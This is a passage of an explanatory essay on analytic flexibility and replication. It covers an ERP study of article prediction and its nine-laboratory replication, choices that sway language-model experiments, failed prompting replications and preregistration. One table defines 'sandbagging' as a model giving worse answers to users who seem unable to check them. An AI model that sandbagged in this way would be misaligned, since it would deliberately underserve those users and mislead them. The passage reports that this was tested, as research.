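Thirty-two people each read 80 sentences at two words per second while 26 electrodes recorded the voltage on their scalps. DeLong and colleagues sorted the articles into ten bins by cloze probability, from 0–10% to 90–100%. For each bin, they averaged the voltage between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the article, first within each reader and then across readers. They then correlated the ten averages with the bins' average cloze probabilities at each electrode.

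The size of the correlation was 0.68 at the top of the head, significant at the 5% level, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.72 across the electrodes. The paper states that cloze probability accounted for up to 52% of the variance in the response to articles, a figure that comes from squaring the largest correlation.

That figure describes ten averages, and averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose going from 0% to 100% cloze changes the response by 1.25 microvolts, and single responses scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts (an invented figure). If the responses are spread evenly over the bins, cloze correlates with single responses at about 0.04 and explains about 0.1% of their variance. Averaging 256 responses in each bin divides the scatter by √256, or 16. The ten averages then correlate with cloze at about 0.5, which is 25% of the variance, although the effect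 of cloze is the same.

A correlation based on ten points is also very uncertain. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.68. It also reports that the lowest bin held 37.5% of the responses and the highest only about 4%. The average for the highest bin was therefore about three times as noisy as the average for the lowest, but both counted equally in the correlation.

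The analysis involved at least six decisions that other researchers could reasonably have made differently, and some later did.

| Decision | 2005 report | Alternatives in later analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 200–500 ms after the article | Each moment separately |
| Electrodes | 26, tested separately | Average of six near the top and back of the head |
| Baseline | None mentioned | Subtract the average voltage from the 100 or 500 ms before the article |
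| Filter | Keep frequencies of 0.2–15 Hz | Leave this filter out |
| Unit of analysis | Ten averages | Every single response |
| Measure of expectation | Cloze as a continuous scale | High against low cloze, or the logarithm of cloze |

Some of these decisions left more room for a favourable choice than others. The time window was the usual one for the N400, and DeLong and colleagues used it for the nouns too. They reported the correlation at every electrode, so readers could see where it was weak. The baseline is less clear. Voltage on the scalp drifts, so researchers usually subtract its average level just before a word. DeLong and colleagues said in 2017 that they had subtracted a 500-millisecond baseline but had mistakenly left this out of the paper.

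The measure of expectation raises the most concern. According to Nieuwland and colleagues, the original team had also analysed the same data by comparing high-cloze with low-cloze articles. That comparison showed no significant effect, and it appeared in DeLong's 2009 thesis but not in the 2005 paper. The team may have preferred the correlation for a sound reason, since they were testing for a graded effect and splitting the articles into two groups discards the gradation. But without a dated analysis plan, readers can't tell which analysis the team would have reported if the comparison had been significant and the correlation had not.

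### How much can flexible analysis inflate false positives?

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so it avoids one 95% of the time. If a researcher runs k independent tests, the chance of avoiding a false positive in all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This comes to 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 74% for 26, the number of electrodes in the 2005 study.

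However, different analyses of the same data are not independent. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, and a window of 200–500 milliseconds shares most of its data with one of 300–500. An effect that appears by chance in one analysis therefore tends to appear in the others, so each extra analysis raises the risk of a false positive by less than an independent test would. Two independent tests at the 5% level have a 9.75% chance of at least one false positive. If their test statistics correlate at 0.9, the chance is about 7%, and if the tests are identical it stays at 5%.

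DeLong and colleagues argued that multiple testing could not explain their result, because the strongest correlations clustered where the N400 is usually largest. Clustering alone is weak evidence, since noise also spreads to neighbouring electrodes. The expected location makes the evidence stronger but does not address the other five decisions. With just two options for each of the six decisions, there are 64 possible analyses. These analyses overlap too much for the formula to apply, but the true false-positive rate could still be well above 5%.

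Researchers can inflate the rate without running all these analyses. Suppose they plot the data, see two conditions separate after 300 milliseconds, and test only the window from 300 to 500. They have run one test, but different noise would have led them to test a different window. Nieuwland and colleagues take this point from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. It applies even to honest researchers who have a sensible reason for each choice.

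### Nine laboratories repeat the experiment

Earlier failures to find the article effect had not settled the question. Ito, Martin and Nieuwland did not find it in two experiments, but they had based them on a later study whose design differed from that of the 2005 study. DeLong and colleagues replied that these experiments added nothing of substance.

Nieuwland and colleagues therefore obtained the original 80 sentences, adapted them for British readers and ran the experiment in nine British laboratories. They kept 334 of 356 participants, with at least 32 in each laboratory, as many as in the whole original sample. A separate group of British students supplied new cloze probabilities, which closely resembled the old ones.

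The researchers preregistered two analyses, one of which repeated the original correlation in each laboratory. No laboratory found the predicted article effect near the top and back of the head, where DeLong and colleagues had found theirs, and in most the correlation went the other way. Two laboratories found a significant effect in the wrong direction. Another found a significant effect in the right direction, but only at a few electrodes at the left front of the head. A team that had only that laboratory's data and could choose its electrodes after seeing the results could have reported a successful replication.

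The other preregistered analysis used every individual response and allowed for differences between readers and between sentences. The estimated change in the article response between 0% and 100% cloze was 0.29 microvolts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.67 (p = .13). Nieuwland and colleagues read an effect of about 1.25 microvolts off the original study's graphs, so even the top of their interval is about half that size.

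The noun effect replicated clearly. Six laboratories found a significant correlation, and the single-response analysis gave an effect of 2.22 microvolts, with an interval from 1.76 to 2.69. Faulty equipment or inattentive readers are therefore unlikely to explain the missing article effect. In a control experiment afterwards, the same participants' brains responded differently to a noun when it followed the wrong article, as in "an kite", so they were sensitive to the rule for "a" and "an", at least when a sentence broke it.

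To explore whether the effect was absent or only small, Nieuwland and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In recordings from the top of the head, the responses to the articles were 77 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of the size reported in 2005. This is strong evidence against the original estimate but little evidence for or against a much smaller effect. A Bayesian analysis of single responses estimated the effect at 0.31 microvolts, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.69, and favoured a small positive effect over none.

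Even that small effect may be partly noise. The researchers ran the same analysis on the period from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the article. The sentences were identical up to that point, so expectation of the article could not have caused a difference. They still found a non-significant trend of 0.16 microvolts in the same direction. Subtracting a 500-millisecond baseline, which better corrects for such earlier differences, cut the article effect from 0.29 to 0.14 microvolts.

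Nieuwland and colleagues conclude that any article effect is either too small to measure without very large samples or dependent on unknown details of the procedure, but they do not reject prediction in general. Readers might predict the sound of "kite" without reacting to "an", because the sentence could still continue with "an old kite". In large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about a third of the time. In Spanish, an article with the wrong gender rules out the expected noun even when other words come between them.

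### Was it a fair repeat?

Critics have pointed to differences in method, such as the use of filler sentences, which are unrelated sentences that make the pattern under study less obvious. The original experiment had 116 of them and the replication had none. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, say this difference may be critical. Because of it, the later study would also not count as a direct replication under Kobrock and Roettger's strict standard.

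The original paper had not mentioned the fillers, and Nieuwland and colleagues say that DeLong's team did not tell them about any when they asked for the materials. Leaving out the fillers also seems likely to make the effect easier to find, because every sentence then contains an article followed by a noun, which should encourage readers to guess the noun. DeLong and colleagues had themselves used the fillers to argue that their readers were not deliberately guessing. The missing fillers mean that the replication was not exact, but they do not explain its result.

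Another objection is that ungrammatical fillers teach readers not to rely on the article. Copeland and Payne (2026) raise this objection against an earlier failed replication in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*. Such fillers cannot explain the nine-laboratory result, because the main experiment contained no fillers and participants saw phrases like "an kite" only afterwards. Using the missing baseline made the article effect smaller, so it doesn't restore the original finding either.

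### Do the reanalyses rescue the effect?

Yan and colleagues argued that cloze probability was the wrong measure. In their view, the brain response to the article should reflect how much the article makes readers revise their expectations about upcoming meaning, and the article's surprisal approximates this well. When they replaced cloze with its logarithm in the nine-laboratory data, they found a significant article effect in one of their analyses (p = .015).

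The change gives much more weight to unlikely articles. Suppose none of the 44 people in the British cloze test continued a sentence with "an". The measured cloze of "an" is then 0%, which has no finite logarithm, so the analyst has to substitute some small value. The true probability might be 2% or 0.2%. These differ by only 1.8 percentage points, but by 3.3 bits of surprisal, as much as 100% and 10% do.

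Nieuwland and colleagues found that the result depended on the articles that nobody had produced. When these were excluded, the trend reversed. The effect was not significant with the 500-millisecond baseline, and taking logarithms also strengthened the spurious trend before the article (p = .058). Yan and colleagues had a theoretical reason for their measure, so it is worth testing on new data. They concluded only that the evidence fits prediction of meaning and that prediction of form needs more work.

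In *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading* (Urbach, DeLong and colleagues, 2020), the original team accepted that the 2005 correlation could have been spurious and that any effect was relatively small. But they objected to looking for it in a single average over one time window and six electrodes. They pooled the original data with two later experiments from their laboratory, for a total of 88 participants and about 12,000 responses, and analysed each electrode every 8 milliseconds.

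At each point, they compared a statistical model that included cloze with one that left it out, using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

K is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better, so cloze has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameter. Urbach and colleagues looked for places where leaving cloze out raised the AIC by more than 4. To meet this threshold with one extra parameter, including cloze must increase 2 ln L by more than 6, which corresponds to p < .014 in an ordinary test at a single point.

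They found such places mainly over the back of the head, about 300–500 milliseconds after the article. They found few in the 1.5 seconds before it, which makes slow drift a less likely explanation. The evidence is still weaker than a new confirmation, because the 2005 experiment supplied about 18% of the responses and the team already knew the results of all three experiments when they selected them. All three tested young adults at the original reading speed, which gave the team a reason to select them, but the selection left out their own experiments with faster presentation and with older readers, which had not shown the effect. Urbach and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

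Pooling other laboratories' data gives more independent support. Nicenboim, Vasishth and Roesler (2020), in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, tested 120 German readers with articles that matched or did not match the gender of an expected noun. Their own result was inconclusive, but when they combined it with public data from recent replication attempts, they found a relatively clear but very small effect in the predicted direction. This is the best reason to think that the effect in the nine-laboratory data is more than noise. However, a reader's response to a German article can show that they expected a noun of a certain gender, but not that they expected its sound, so the pooled effect supports prediction in general better than it supports the specific claim made in 2005.

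A different method also provides evidence that readers predict word forms. Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023) compared patterns of brain activity before the expected word appeared. They found signs of a shared word form when two sentences led readers to expect the same form with different meanings, such as a financial "bank" and a river "bank". This conceptual replication makes the theory more credible, but it cannot show that the 2005 analysis measured what it was supposed to measure. In their 2026 review, Copeland and Payne still describe the article effect as small and hard to replicate, and call for more evidence on when readers predict the sound of a word.

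### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

Preregistration stops the data from influencing the choice of test, or at least makes any change visible. In the nine-laboratory study, it let readers tell the two planned analyses from the many that followed. It also specified where on the head the article effect should appear, so nobody could count the stray correlations at the front as a success.

Preregistration does not guarantee a good plan. Nieuwland and colleagues preregistered a 100-millisecond baseline and later found that a 500-millisecond baseline corrected better for earlier differences. Urbach and colleagues criticized another part of the plan, its single time window. Researchers can depart from a plan for good reasons if they say so, but the new result then needs its own confirmation. A preregistered test also still produces a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

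Multiverse analysis deals with the same problem after the data have been collected. The researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, runs every combination and reports all the results. If the effect appears only with one filter or one baseline, readers can see that. The published analyses of single responses in the nine-laboratory data already form a small, incomplete multiverse.

| Analysis of the article effect | Estimate in microvolts (95% interval) | p |
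|---|---|---|
| Cloze, 100 ms baseline (preregistered) | 0.29 (−0.08 to 0.67) | .13 |
| Same, allowing for readers' comprehension scores | 0.24 (−0.17 to 0.64) | .26 |
| Cloze, 500 ms baseline | 0.14 (−0.25 to 0.53) | .50 |
| High against low cloze, either baseline | – | Not significant |
| Logarithm of cloze (Yan and colleagues) | – | .015 |
| Logarithm of cloze, 500 ms baseline | – | Not significant |

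Whether the effect in the table is significant depends on the measure of expectation and the baseline, but the estimates that Nieuwland and colleagues give in microvolts are all positive and far below 1.25. Anyone who saw only the fifth row would think that the effect had replicated. A full multiverse analysis would combine these options with different time windows, electrodes and filters.

Running many analyses of the same data has its own weaknesses. Researchers still have to decide which analyses are defensible, and including many poor ones can hide a real effect. The analyses also aren't independent evidence, since twenty that agree may all reflect the same accident in one set of recordings, which only new data can expose. Nor does the method correct a flaw in the design, like the one suspected in the 2004 digging-in experiment.

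## Analysis choices in experiments on language models

The 2005 study of "a" and "an" involved at least six debatable decisions. An experiment on a language model usually involves more, and the researcher can revisit most of them in an afternoon.

### Where the choices arise

The researcher first chooses a model. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which reanalysed published social science in many different ways, found that swapping one language model for another could change the estimates. Companies can also update a model without changing its name.

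The wording of the prompt can also change a result. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much accuracy models gain from writing out their reasoning before they answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rewording the one sentence that asked for the final answer changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs.

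Temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token. At 0, the system always picks the most probable one. Temperature can matter less than other analysis choices. When Ariel and colleagues raised it to 0.7 for five models, the gains changed by less than a point.

A program then has to find the answer in the model's text. One large Qwen model was supposed to put its answer in a box, but on GSM8K it usually gave the answer without one (31,129 of 38,251 replies). A parser that accepts only boxed answers would reject every unboxed reply, including the correct ones.

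Parsing errors can also favour one condition. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared two ways of recording uncertainty in an AI system's notes, and used a second model to judge whether the uncertainty survived when the notes were shortened. If a shortened note still contained two signs of uncertainty, the judge's reply often broke the required data format, and the program recorded the uncertainty as lost. This happened more often with one type of note. The other type's advantage was 9.3 points before Kwon fixed the error and 4.0 points in a rerun afterwards.

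The researcher has to decide how to treat unreadable answers. Suppose a model gives 150 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 that the program can't parse. Its accuracy is 75% if the 30 count as wrong and 88% if the researcher leaves them out.

The scoring method can also change the result. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used a program that marked a reply correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" got credit when the answer was Hopper. By this measure, the model Mistral-7B corrected 71% of its errors in one condition. The figure was 25% when another language model scored the full replies.

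The metric determines what counts as success, for instance whether a nearly correct sum earns partial credit, or which rhymes count as planned. Finally, the researcher picks a statistical test. Suppose a new prompt raises the number of correct answers from 105 to 118 out of 150, by fixing 20 errors and introducing 7. An unpaired chi-squared test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, gives p = .09. McNemar's test, which compares the 20 fixed errors with the 7 new ones, gives p = .01. McNemar's test is the right one here because both prompts used the same questions, but readers can't run it if they see only the two percentages.

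### Counting the possible analyses

A modest set of options for each choice soon multiplies.

| Choice | Example options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three models | 3 |
| Prompt | Four wordings | 4 |
| Temperature | 0 or 0.7 | 2 |
| Parsing | Required format only, or any recognisable answer | 2 |
| Unparsed answers | Count as wrong, or exclude | 2 |
| Scorer | Word-matching program, or second model | 2 |
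| Metric | All or nothing, or partial credit | 2 |
| Test | Two defensible tests | 2 |

Three models, four prompts and two temperatures give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 sets of answers. With five two-way choices, the researcher can analyse each set in 2⁵ = 32 ways, which makes 768 analyses in total. These analyses overlap heavily, so the false-positive formula for independent tests does not apply.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen (the anchor). The experiment covered all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below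 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

A careful researcher would have less freedom than this range suggests, because they would average over the five questions instead of reporting one. Some of the differences between models may also be real. But Vaccaro's point holds for selective reporting, since a researcher could pick three models that show anchoring and present their agreement as evidence of a general effect.

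The time and money needed for experiments on people limit this kind of search. Repeating the article experiment once took nine laboratories and 334 participants, so nobody could quietly try 24 versions and publish only the best. With a model, another version may take seconds and cost pennies, and the discarded versions leave no public record.

Low cost also removes the main excuse for reporting only one version. Ariel and colleagues averaged each model's gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and kept another 24 draws to check their conclusions. They paid $12.64 to have a second model check which of about 2,500 answers contained reasoning.

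### Five prompting effects that mostly failed to replicate

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested five published claims about how prompts affect accuracy. They ran the tests in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3, all at temperature 0. Because many published test questions contain mistakes, they hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, NumGLUE, ScienceQA and the Cognitive Reflection Test.

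| Technique | Change to the prompt | Average change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Add "Let's think step by step" | 0% | .80 |
| Expert role | Tell the model that it is an expert | +1% | .21 |
| Emotional appeal | Add, for example, "This is very important to my career" | +1% | .74 |
| Sandbagging | Describe the user as very educated | −1% | .20 |
| Sandbagging | Describe the user as very uneducated | −1% | .27 |
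| Re-reading | Repeat the question | Significant gain for the Llama 3 models only | < .05 |

"Sandbagging" here means giving worse answers to users who seem unable to check them.

The original studies had claimed much larger effects. An earlier study of the step-by-step instruction had reported an average improvement of about 36%. The paper on emotional appeals had claimed a relative improvement of 115%, but that figure was based on the best of 11 phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the paper's own published results over all the phrases, the improvement was 2.58%.

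The other failures are harder to interpret. They were conceptual replications, with different questions and mostly different models. For one model on one benchmark, a difference had to reach roughly ten points to be significant. The published statistics also appear to come from an unpaired test, which makes real differences harder to detect when both conditions use the same questions. The averages over all models and benchmarks are more precise, and they are evidence against large, general improvements.

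Another problem with the chain-of-thought result is that the models could also reason in the control condition. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters in that condition and 931 when told to think step by step. Vaugrante and colleagues suspected that newer models reason by default, but they also found no significant benefit for GPT-3.5, which often didn't reason unless told to.

### What later studies found

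Ariel and colleagues measured how much this problem matters by comparing step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked the model to give the final answer without any working. For the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens. Even when they forbade working outright, 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download) wrote long replies about a third of the time, and many of these contained reasoning.

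In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), step-by-step reasoning raised the score of the most accurate model tested, Qwen4-Max, on competition mathematics by only 2.7 points over a control condition that asked for a direct answer, but by 16.0 points over one that forced a direct answer. A small measured gain can therefore mean that the model was already reasoning in the control condition. The paper also reports that models specialised for reasoning write out their steps without being told to. Forcing an answer is an imperfect control too, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can itself affect accuracy.

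Findings on expert roles have changed less. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the role description could lower accuracy by almost 30 points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 1,140 questions and found that expert roles barely changed overall quality but made answers harder to read and more expert-sounding. Emotional appeals also look weak as a general method. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that they changed accuracy only slightly on average, and that the effect varied with the task, the model and the emotion.

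Prompt repetition has fared best. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so repeating a prompt lets it process the beginning again with the end available. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models, asking them not to reason. At a lenient significance threshold of p < .1, repetition improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and reduced it in none. When they asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22.

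This suggests that repetition helps mainly when a model does not write out its reasoning. That limit might explain why Vaugrante and colleagues, who let their models reason, found a benefit only for Llama 3. Leviathan and colleagues tested models both with and without reasoning, which is better than proposing the limit after a failed replication. But the comparison is not exact, because they used fewer benchmarks with reasoning and some of the 70 comparisons used tasks they had designed to show the benefit.

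### Can a metric create a sudden ability?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Such abilities matter for safety because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from the researchers' choice of metric.

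Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, explains in its account of the work that an exact-match metric treats a sum with one wrong digit as a complete failure. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 in successively larger models, the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 6 to 8 to 9.5, but exact-match accuracy goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden leap.

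Exact matches are the right measure for someone who needs correct sums, while digit-level scores are more informative for someone forecasting progress. With either metric, a jump in the score does not prove that the underlying computation changed abruptly.

Later work has narrowed the mirage argument. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects the view that all sudden abilities are illusions and says that whether one is depends on the task and on how the model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points to another cause of sudden jumps, the random seed that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. On tasks that required networks to handle longer inputs than before, networks of the same size tended to do either well or badly. A jump could appear when, by chance, a network of one size did badly and one of the next size did well, while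 other seeds gave a smooth curve.

### A proposal to preregister AI experiments

Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister behavioural experiments on AI systems, and offers a template. Researchers must record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for unreadable answers and refusals, and the version and instructions of any model used as a judge. They must also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to test several models or wordings, they must list them all in advance and report every result.

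Vaccaro argues for registration even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because the low cost makes hidden searches easy. The argument is a reply to the objection that registration is pointless for such experiments, since anyone who doubts a result can run them again. Published code lets others reproduce the final result, but it does not show which versions the researchers tried and dropped.

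A plan can cover a whole set of versions of the experiment, and researchers can still report unexpected discoveries if they label them as exploratory. This addresses others' worries that a plan fixes one arbitrary version or discourages such discoveries.

Private testing is a more serious problem. A researcher can run the whole study, find a version that works and then register it as a prediction. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to state that data collection has not begun and to report any earlier tests, which makes cheating riskier but still relies on honesty. Human studies face the same problem, but secretly recruiting a second set of participants is much harder than rerunning a script. A stronger safeguard would be to register the plan before somebody else writes the test material, or to apply the plan to a model that its developer has not yet released.

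The evidence that preregistration improves research comes mainly from studies of people, where preregistered experiments tend to report smaller effects and more null results. For AI experiments, the evidence so far consists only of individual cases, but two from 2026 show how preregistration can affect a conclusion.

### Two failed predictions about confidence

Tran asked language models trivia questions and then sent a follow-up message. Some messages supplied a right or wrong answer, while others only repeated the question, agreed or objected. Tran measured confidence in several ways, including the number a model stated and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether its first answer was correct.

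The registered plan contained two hypotheses about what would happen when a user argued for a wrong answer. One was that the model's stated confidence would rise while the probe's estimate would not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other was that the probe would predict whether the model's second answer was correct better than stated confidence did. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

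The results supported neither hypothesis under the rule fixed in advance. Tran reported this and investigated a pattern noticed in the data, in which different measures of confidence responded to different parts of the user's message. The paper labels all its results exploratory except those from two later registered studies. Without the plan, readers could easily have mistaken the new pattern for the original prediction.

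The later studies looked at errors that persisted after the user repeated the question. Tran predicted that further messages would rarely correct these errors unless the messages supplied an answer. The claim would fail for a model if any other type of message corrected 15% or more of its persistent errors. With the registered word-matching scorer, no other type of message reached 15%.

For Llama-3-8B, though, the conclusion depended on the scoring method. Word matching showed that one type of message corrected 15 of 160 errors (9.4%), while labels from language models put the figure at 24 of 160, exactly 15%. But nine of those 24 answers had already been correct under the new labels. Applying the same labels to the starting set gave a rate of 15 of 149 (10.1%), though Tran made that correction after seeing the data. The claim stood because the plan had made word matching the main scorer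 and the judge model had failed a registered accuracy check. Registering the plan prevented a convenient switch of scorer but didn't ensure that word matching was accurate.

### A replication with failure defined in advance

Kwon studied AI systems that shorten their notes to save space. A claim marked as a rumour in the notes may appear as fact in the shortened version. Kwon wrote each claim in two forms with the same information about its source and certainty. One form used labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", and the other put the information in brackets after the claim. A model shortened both under the same tight word limits. Without being told which form had been used, a judge model then classified each result as presenting the claim as fact, presenting it as uncertain or leaving it out.

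In an early test with ten claims about office work, labelled fields had an advantage of only 3.7 points, with an interval that included zero. Kwon then expanded the set to 60 claims on more varied subjects, and the advantage grew to 15.8 points on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.3 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Kwon wrote the 50 new claims after seeing the null result and might have favoured ones that suited the hypothesis.

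To deal with this, Kwon wrote another 60 claims and published them with a prediction and a decision rule before running the test on Haiku. Each claim would count for whichever form preserved its uncertainty more often. If a sign test on these counts gave p ≥ .05, the effect would count as not replicated and Kwon would describe the paper's main claim as "not shown". If the average advantage fell outside 8 to 25 points, the prediction about its size would count as failed. The plan allowed one run, with three repeats at each of two word limits, and no additions afterwards.

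Uncertainty was preserved in 28.6% of cases with labelled fields and 13.1% with brackets, a 15.6-point advantage for labelled fields (95% interval 11.4 to 20.0). Labelled fields did better on 38 claims, brackets did better on one, and the two tied on 21. The effect replicated by the published rule.

This makes it unlikely that the earlier result came from choosing claims that happened to work. Some doubt remains because the same person wrote the new claims, and Haiku both shortened the notes and judged them. The replication also did not test why labelled fields help. In separate comparisons on the earlier 60 claims, stating the source and certainty in full sentences instead of a short phrase increased the share of cases that preserved uncertainty by 12.5 percentage points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet. A researcher who tested only one model might have concluded that full sentences were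 the main reason for the effect or that they made no difference, depending on the model.

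## Sample size and what counts as an independent observation

Preregistration can't make a small experiment precise. Kwon's first test, with only ten claims, was inconclusive, and no analysis plan would have changed that. Precision depends on how many observations a researcher has and whether they are independent. Independence is easy to misjudge when a model can answer the same prompt thousands of times.

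### How small studies exaggerate

The power of a study is the probability that it gives a significant result if the true effect has a particular size. Suppose a construction slows readers by 10 ms and an experiment measures the slowdown with a standard error of 15 ms. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over many repeats of the experiment. At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here above 29.4 ms or below −29.4 ms.

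If the estimates follow a bell curve around 10 ms, 9.8% of them fall above 29.4 ms and 0.4% fall below −29.4 ms. Power is therefore about 10%. An accurate estimate of 10 ms would not be significant, so all the significant estimates are inaccurate. They average about 36 ms in size, more than three times the true effect, and about 4% have the wrong sign.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. Both shrink as precision improves. With a standard error of 3.6 ms, power is about 80%, significant estimates average about 11 ms, and sign errors almost never occur. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so reaching 3.6 ms takes roughly 18 times as much data.

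When journals prefer significant results, they fill the literature with exaggerated estimates. Psychologists call this the significance filter. These estimates also mislead researchers who plan replications. A researcher who trusts the published estimate of 36 ms and repeats the same design will expect 67% power, but the actual power is 10%. The replication will probably fail, and the effect will seem to have disappeared.

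These calculations need a guess at the true effect, which nobody knows. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the calculations are a poor guide for designing studies or interpreting results. Among other alternatives, it recommends reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant. In the example this is 29.4 ms, so a reader who expects an effect of about 10 ms can see that any significant estimate would be at least about three times that size.

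### Seven repeats of a German reading study

Vasishth, Mertzen and colleagues (2018), in *The statistical significance filter leads to overoptimistic expectations of replicability*, looked for this pattern in real data. They repeated two eye-tracking experiments by Levy and Keller (2013) on how people read a German verb at the end of its clause. If readers predict the verb from the words before it, extra phrases before the verb should speed up reading. If they have to retrieve the verb's subject from memory, the extra phrases should slow reading because they put the subject further away.

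Levy and Keller found support for both the idea that earlier phrases help readers predict a verb and the idea that they strain memory. In a simple clause about a man who hid a football from a boy, readers spent 80 ms less on the verb when the phrase for "from the boy" came before it in the same clause. In a more complex relative clause ("the classmate who hid the football"), readers slowed down just after the verb when two such phrases came before it. Levy and Keller concluded that when a sentence is demanding, the strain on memory slows readers more than prediction helps them. Each experiment had 28 readers and 24 items.

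Vasishth and colleagues repeated both experiments with the same numbers of readers and items, once with self-paced reading and once with eye tracking. They then ran three tests of the comparison behind the main conclusion, which was whether extra distance slows reading more in the complex clause than in the simple one. The last test had 100 readers, bringing the total to 268. In the table, positive numbers support the original claim, and the interactions are on the researchers' scale, half the difference between two differences.

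| Claim | Original estimate in ms (95% interval) | Self-paced repeat | Eye-tracking repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra phrase speeds up the verb | 80 (16 to 153) | −10 (−45 to 28) | 18 (−19 to 54) |
| Two phrases together slow readers in the complex clause | 82 (19 to 146) | −16 (−47 to 15) | 28 (−19 to 79) |
| Distance costs more in the complex clause | 52 (−9 to 110) | −5 (−43 to 30) | 14 (−20 to 48) |
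| Same, 100 readers | – | – | 8 (−11 to 26) |

None of the repeats would count as statistically significant. A second standard is whether the new estimate falls inside the original interval. By that standard, the eye-tracking repeats of the first two effects succeeded and the self-paced reading repeats failed. This standard is easier to meet when the original study was imprecise, because the original interval is wider. Levy and Keller had not formally tested the third claim, and when Vasishth and colleagues tested it on the original data, the interval included zero.

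Using simulated data based on the first experiment, Vasishth and colleagues estimated that a study with 28 readers and 24 items would have 13% power to detect an effect of 30 ms, 41% for 50 ms and 75% for 80 ms. If those figures apply to all four repeats of the two significant effects, the chance of four non-significant results would be about 0.4% if the true effects were 80 ms and 57% if they were 30 ms. The repeats are therefore good evidence that the original estimates were too large, but they provide little evidence about whether smaller effects exist, and Vasishth and colleagues make no stronger claim.

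They also repeatedly drew random groups of 28 from their 100 readers and estimated how much distance slowed reading in each group. The estimates varied widely around the full sample's 22 ms, and the groups with significant results overestimated it. Filtering for significance therefore inflated estimates from real readers, and differences in materials or procedure cannot be the cause.

These differences complicate the comparison with the original 2013 experiments. The self-paced experiments changed the method, so they are not direct replications by Kobrock and Roettger's standard. The new readers were students in Potsdam, while the original readers were German speakers living in Edinburgh. The sentences were also so hard that people answered only 60–69% of the yes/no questions correctly in the original experiments and their first four repeats.

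### An effect that needed hundreds of readers

Low power can also make a real effect fail to replicate. In 2013, Fine and colleagues tested for rapid syntactic adaptation, in which readers quickly get used to unexpected grammar. They used sentences such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid." Most readers first take the soldiers to be giving the warning, then slow down at "conducted," which shows that the soldiers received it. This slowdown, called the garden-path effect, shrinks as people read more sentences like this, perhaps because they come to expect the structure.

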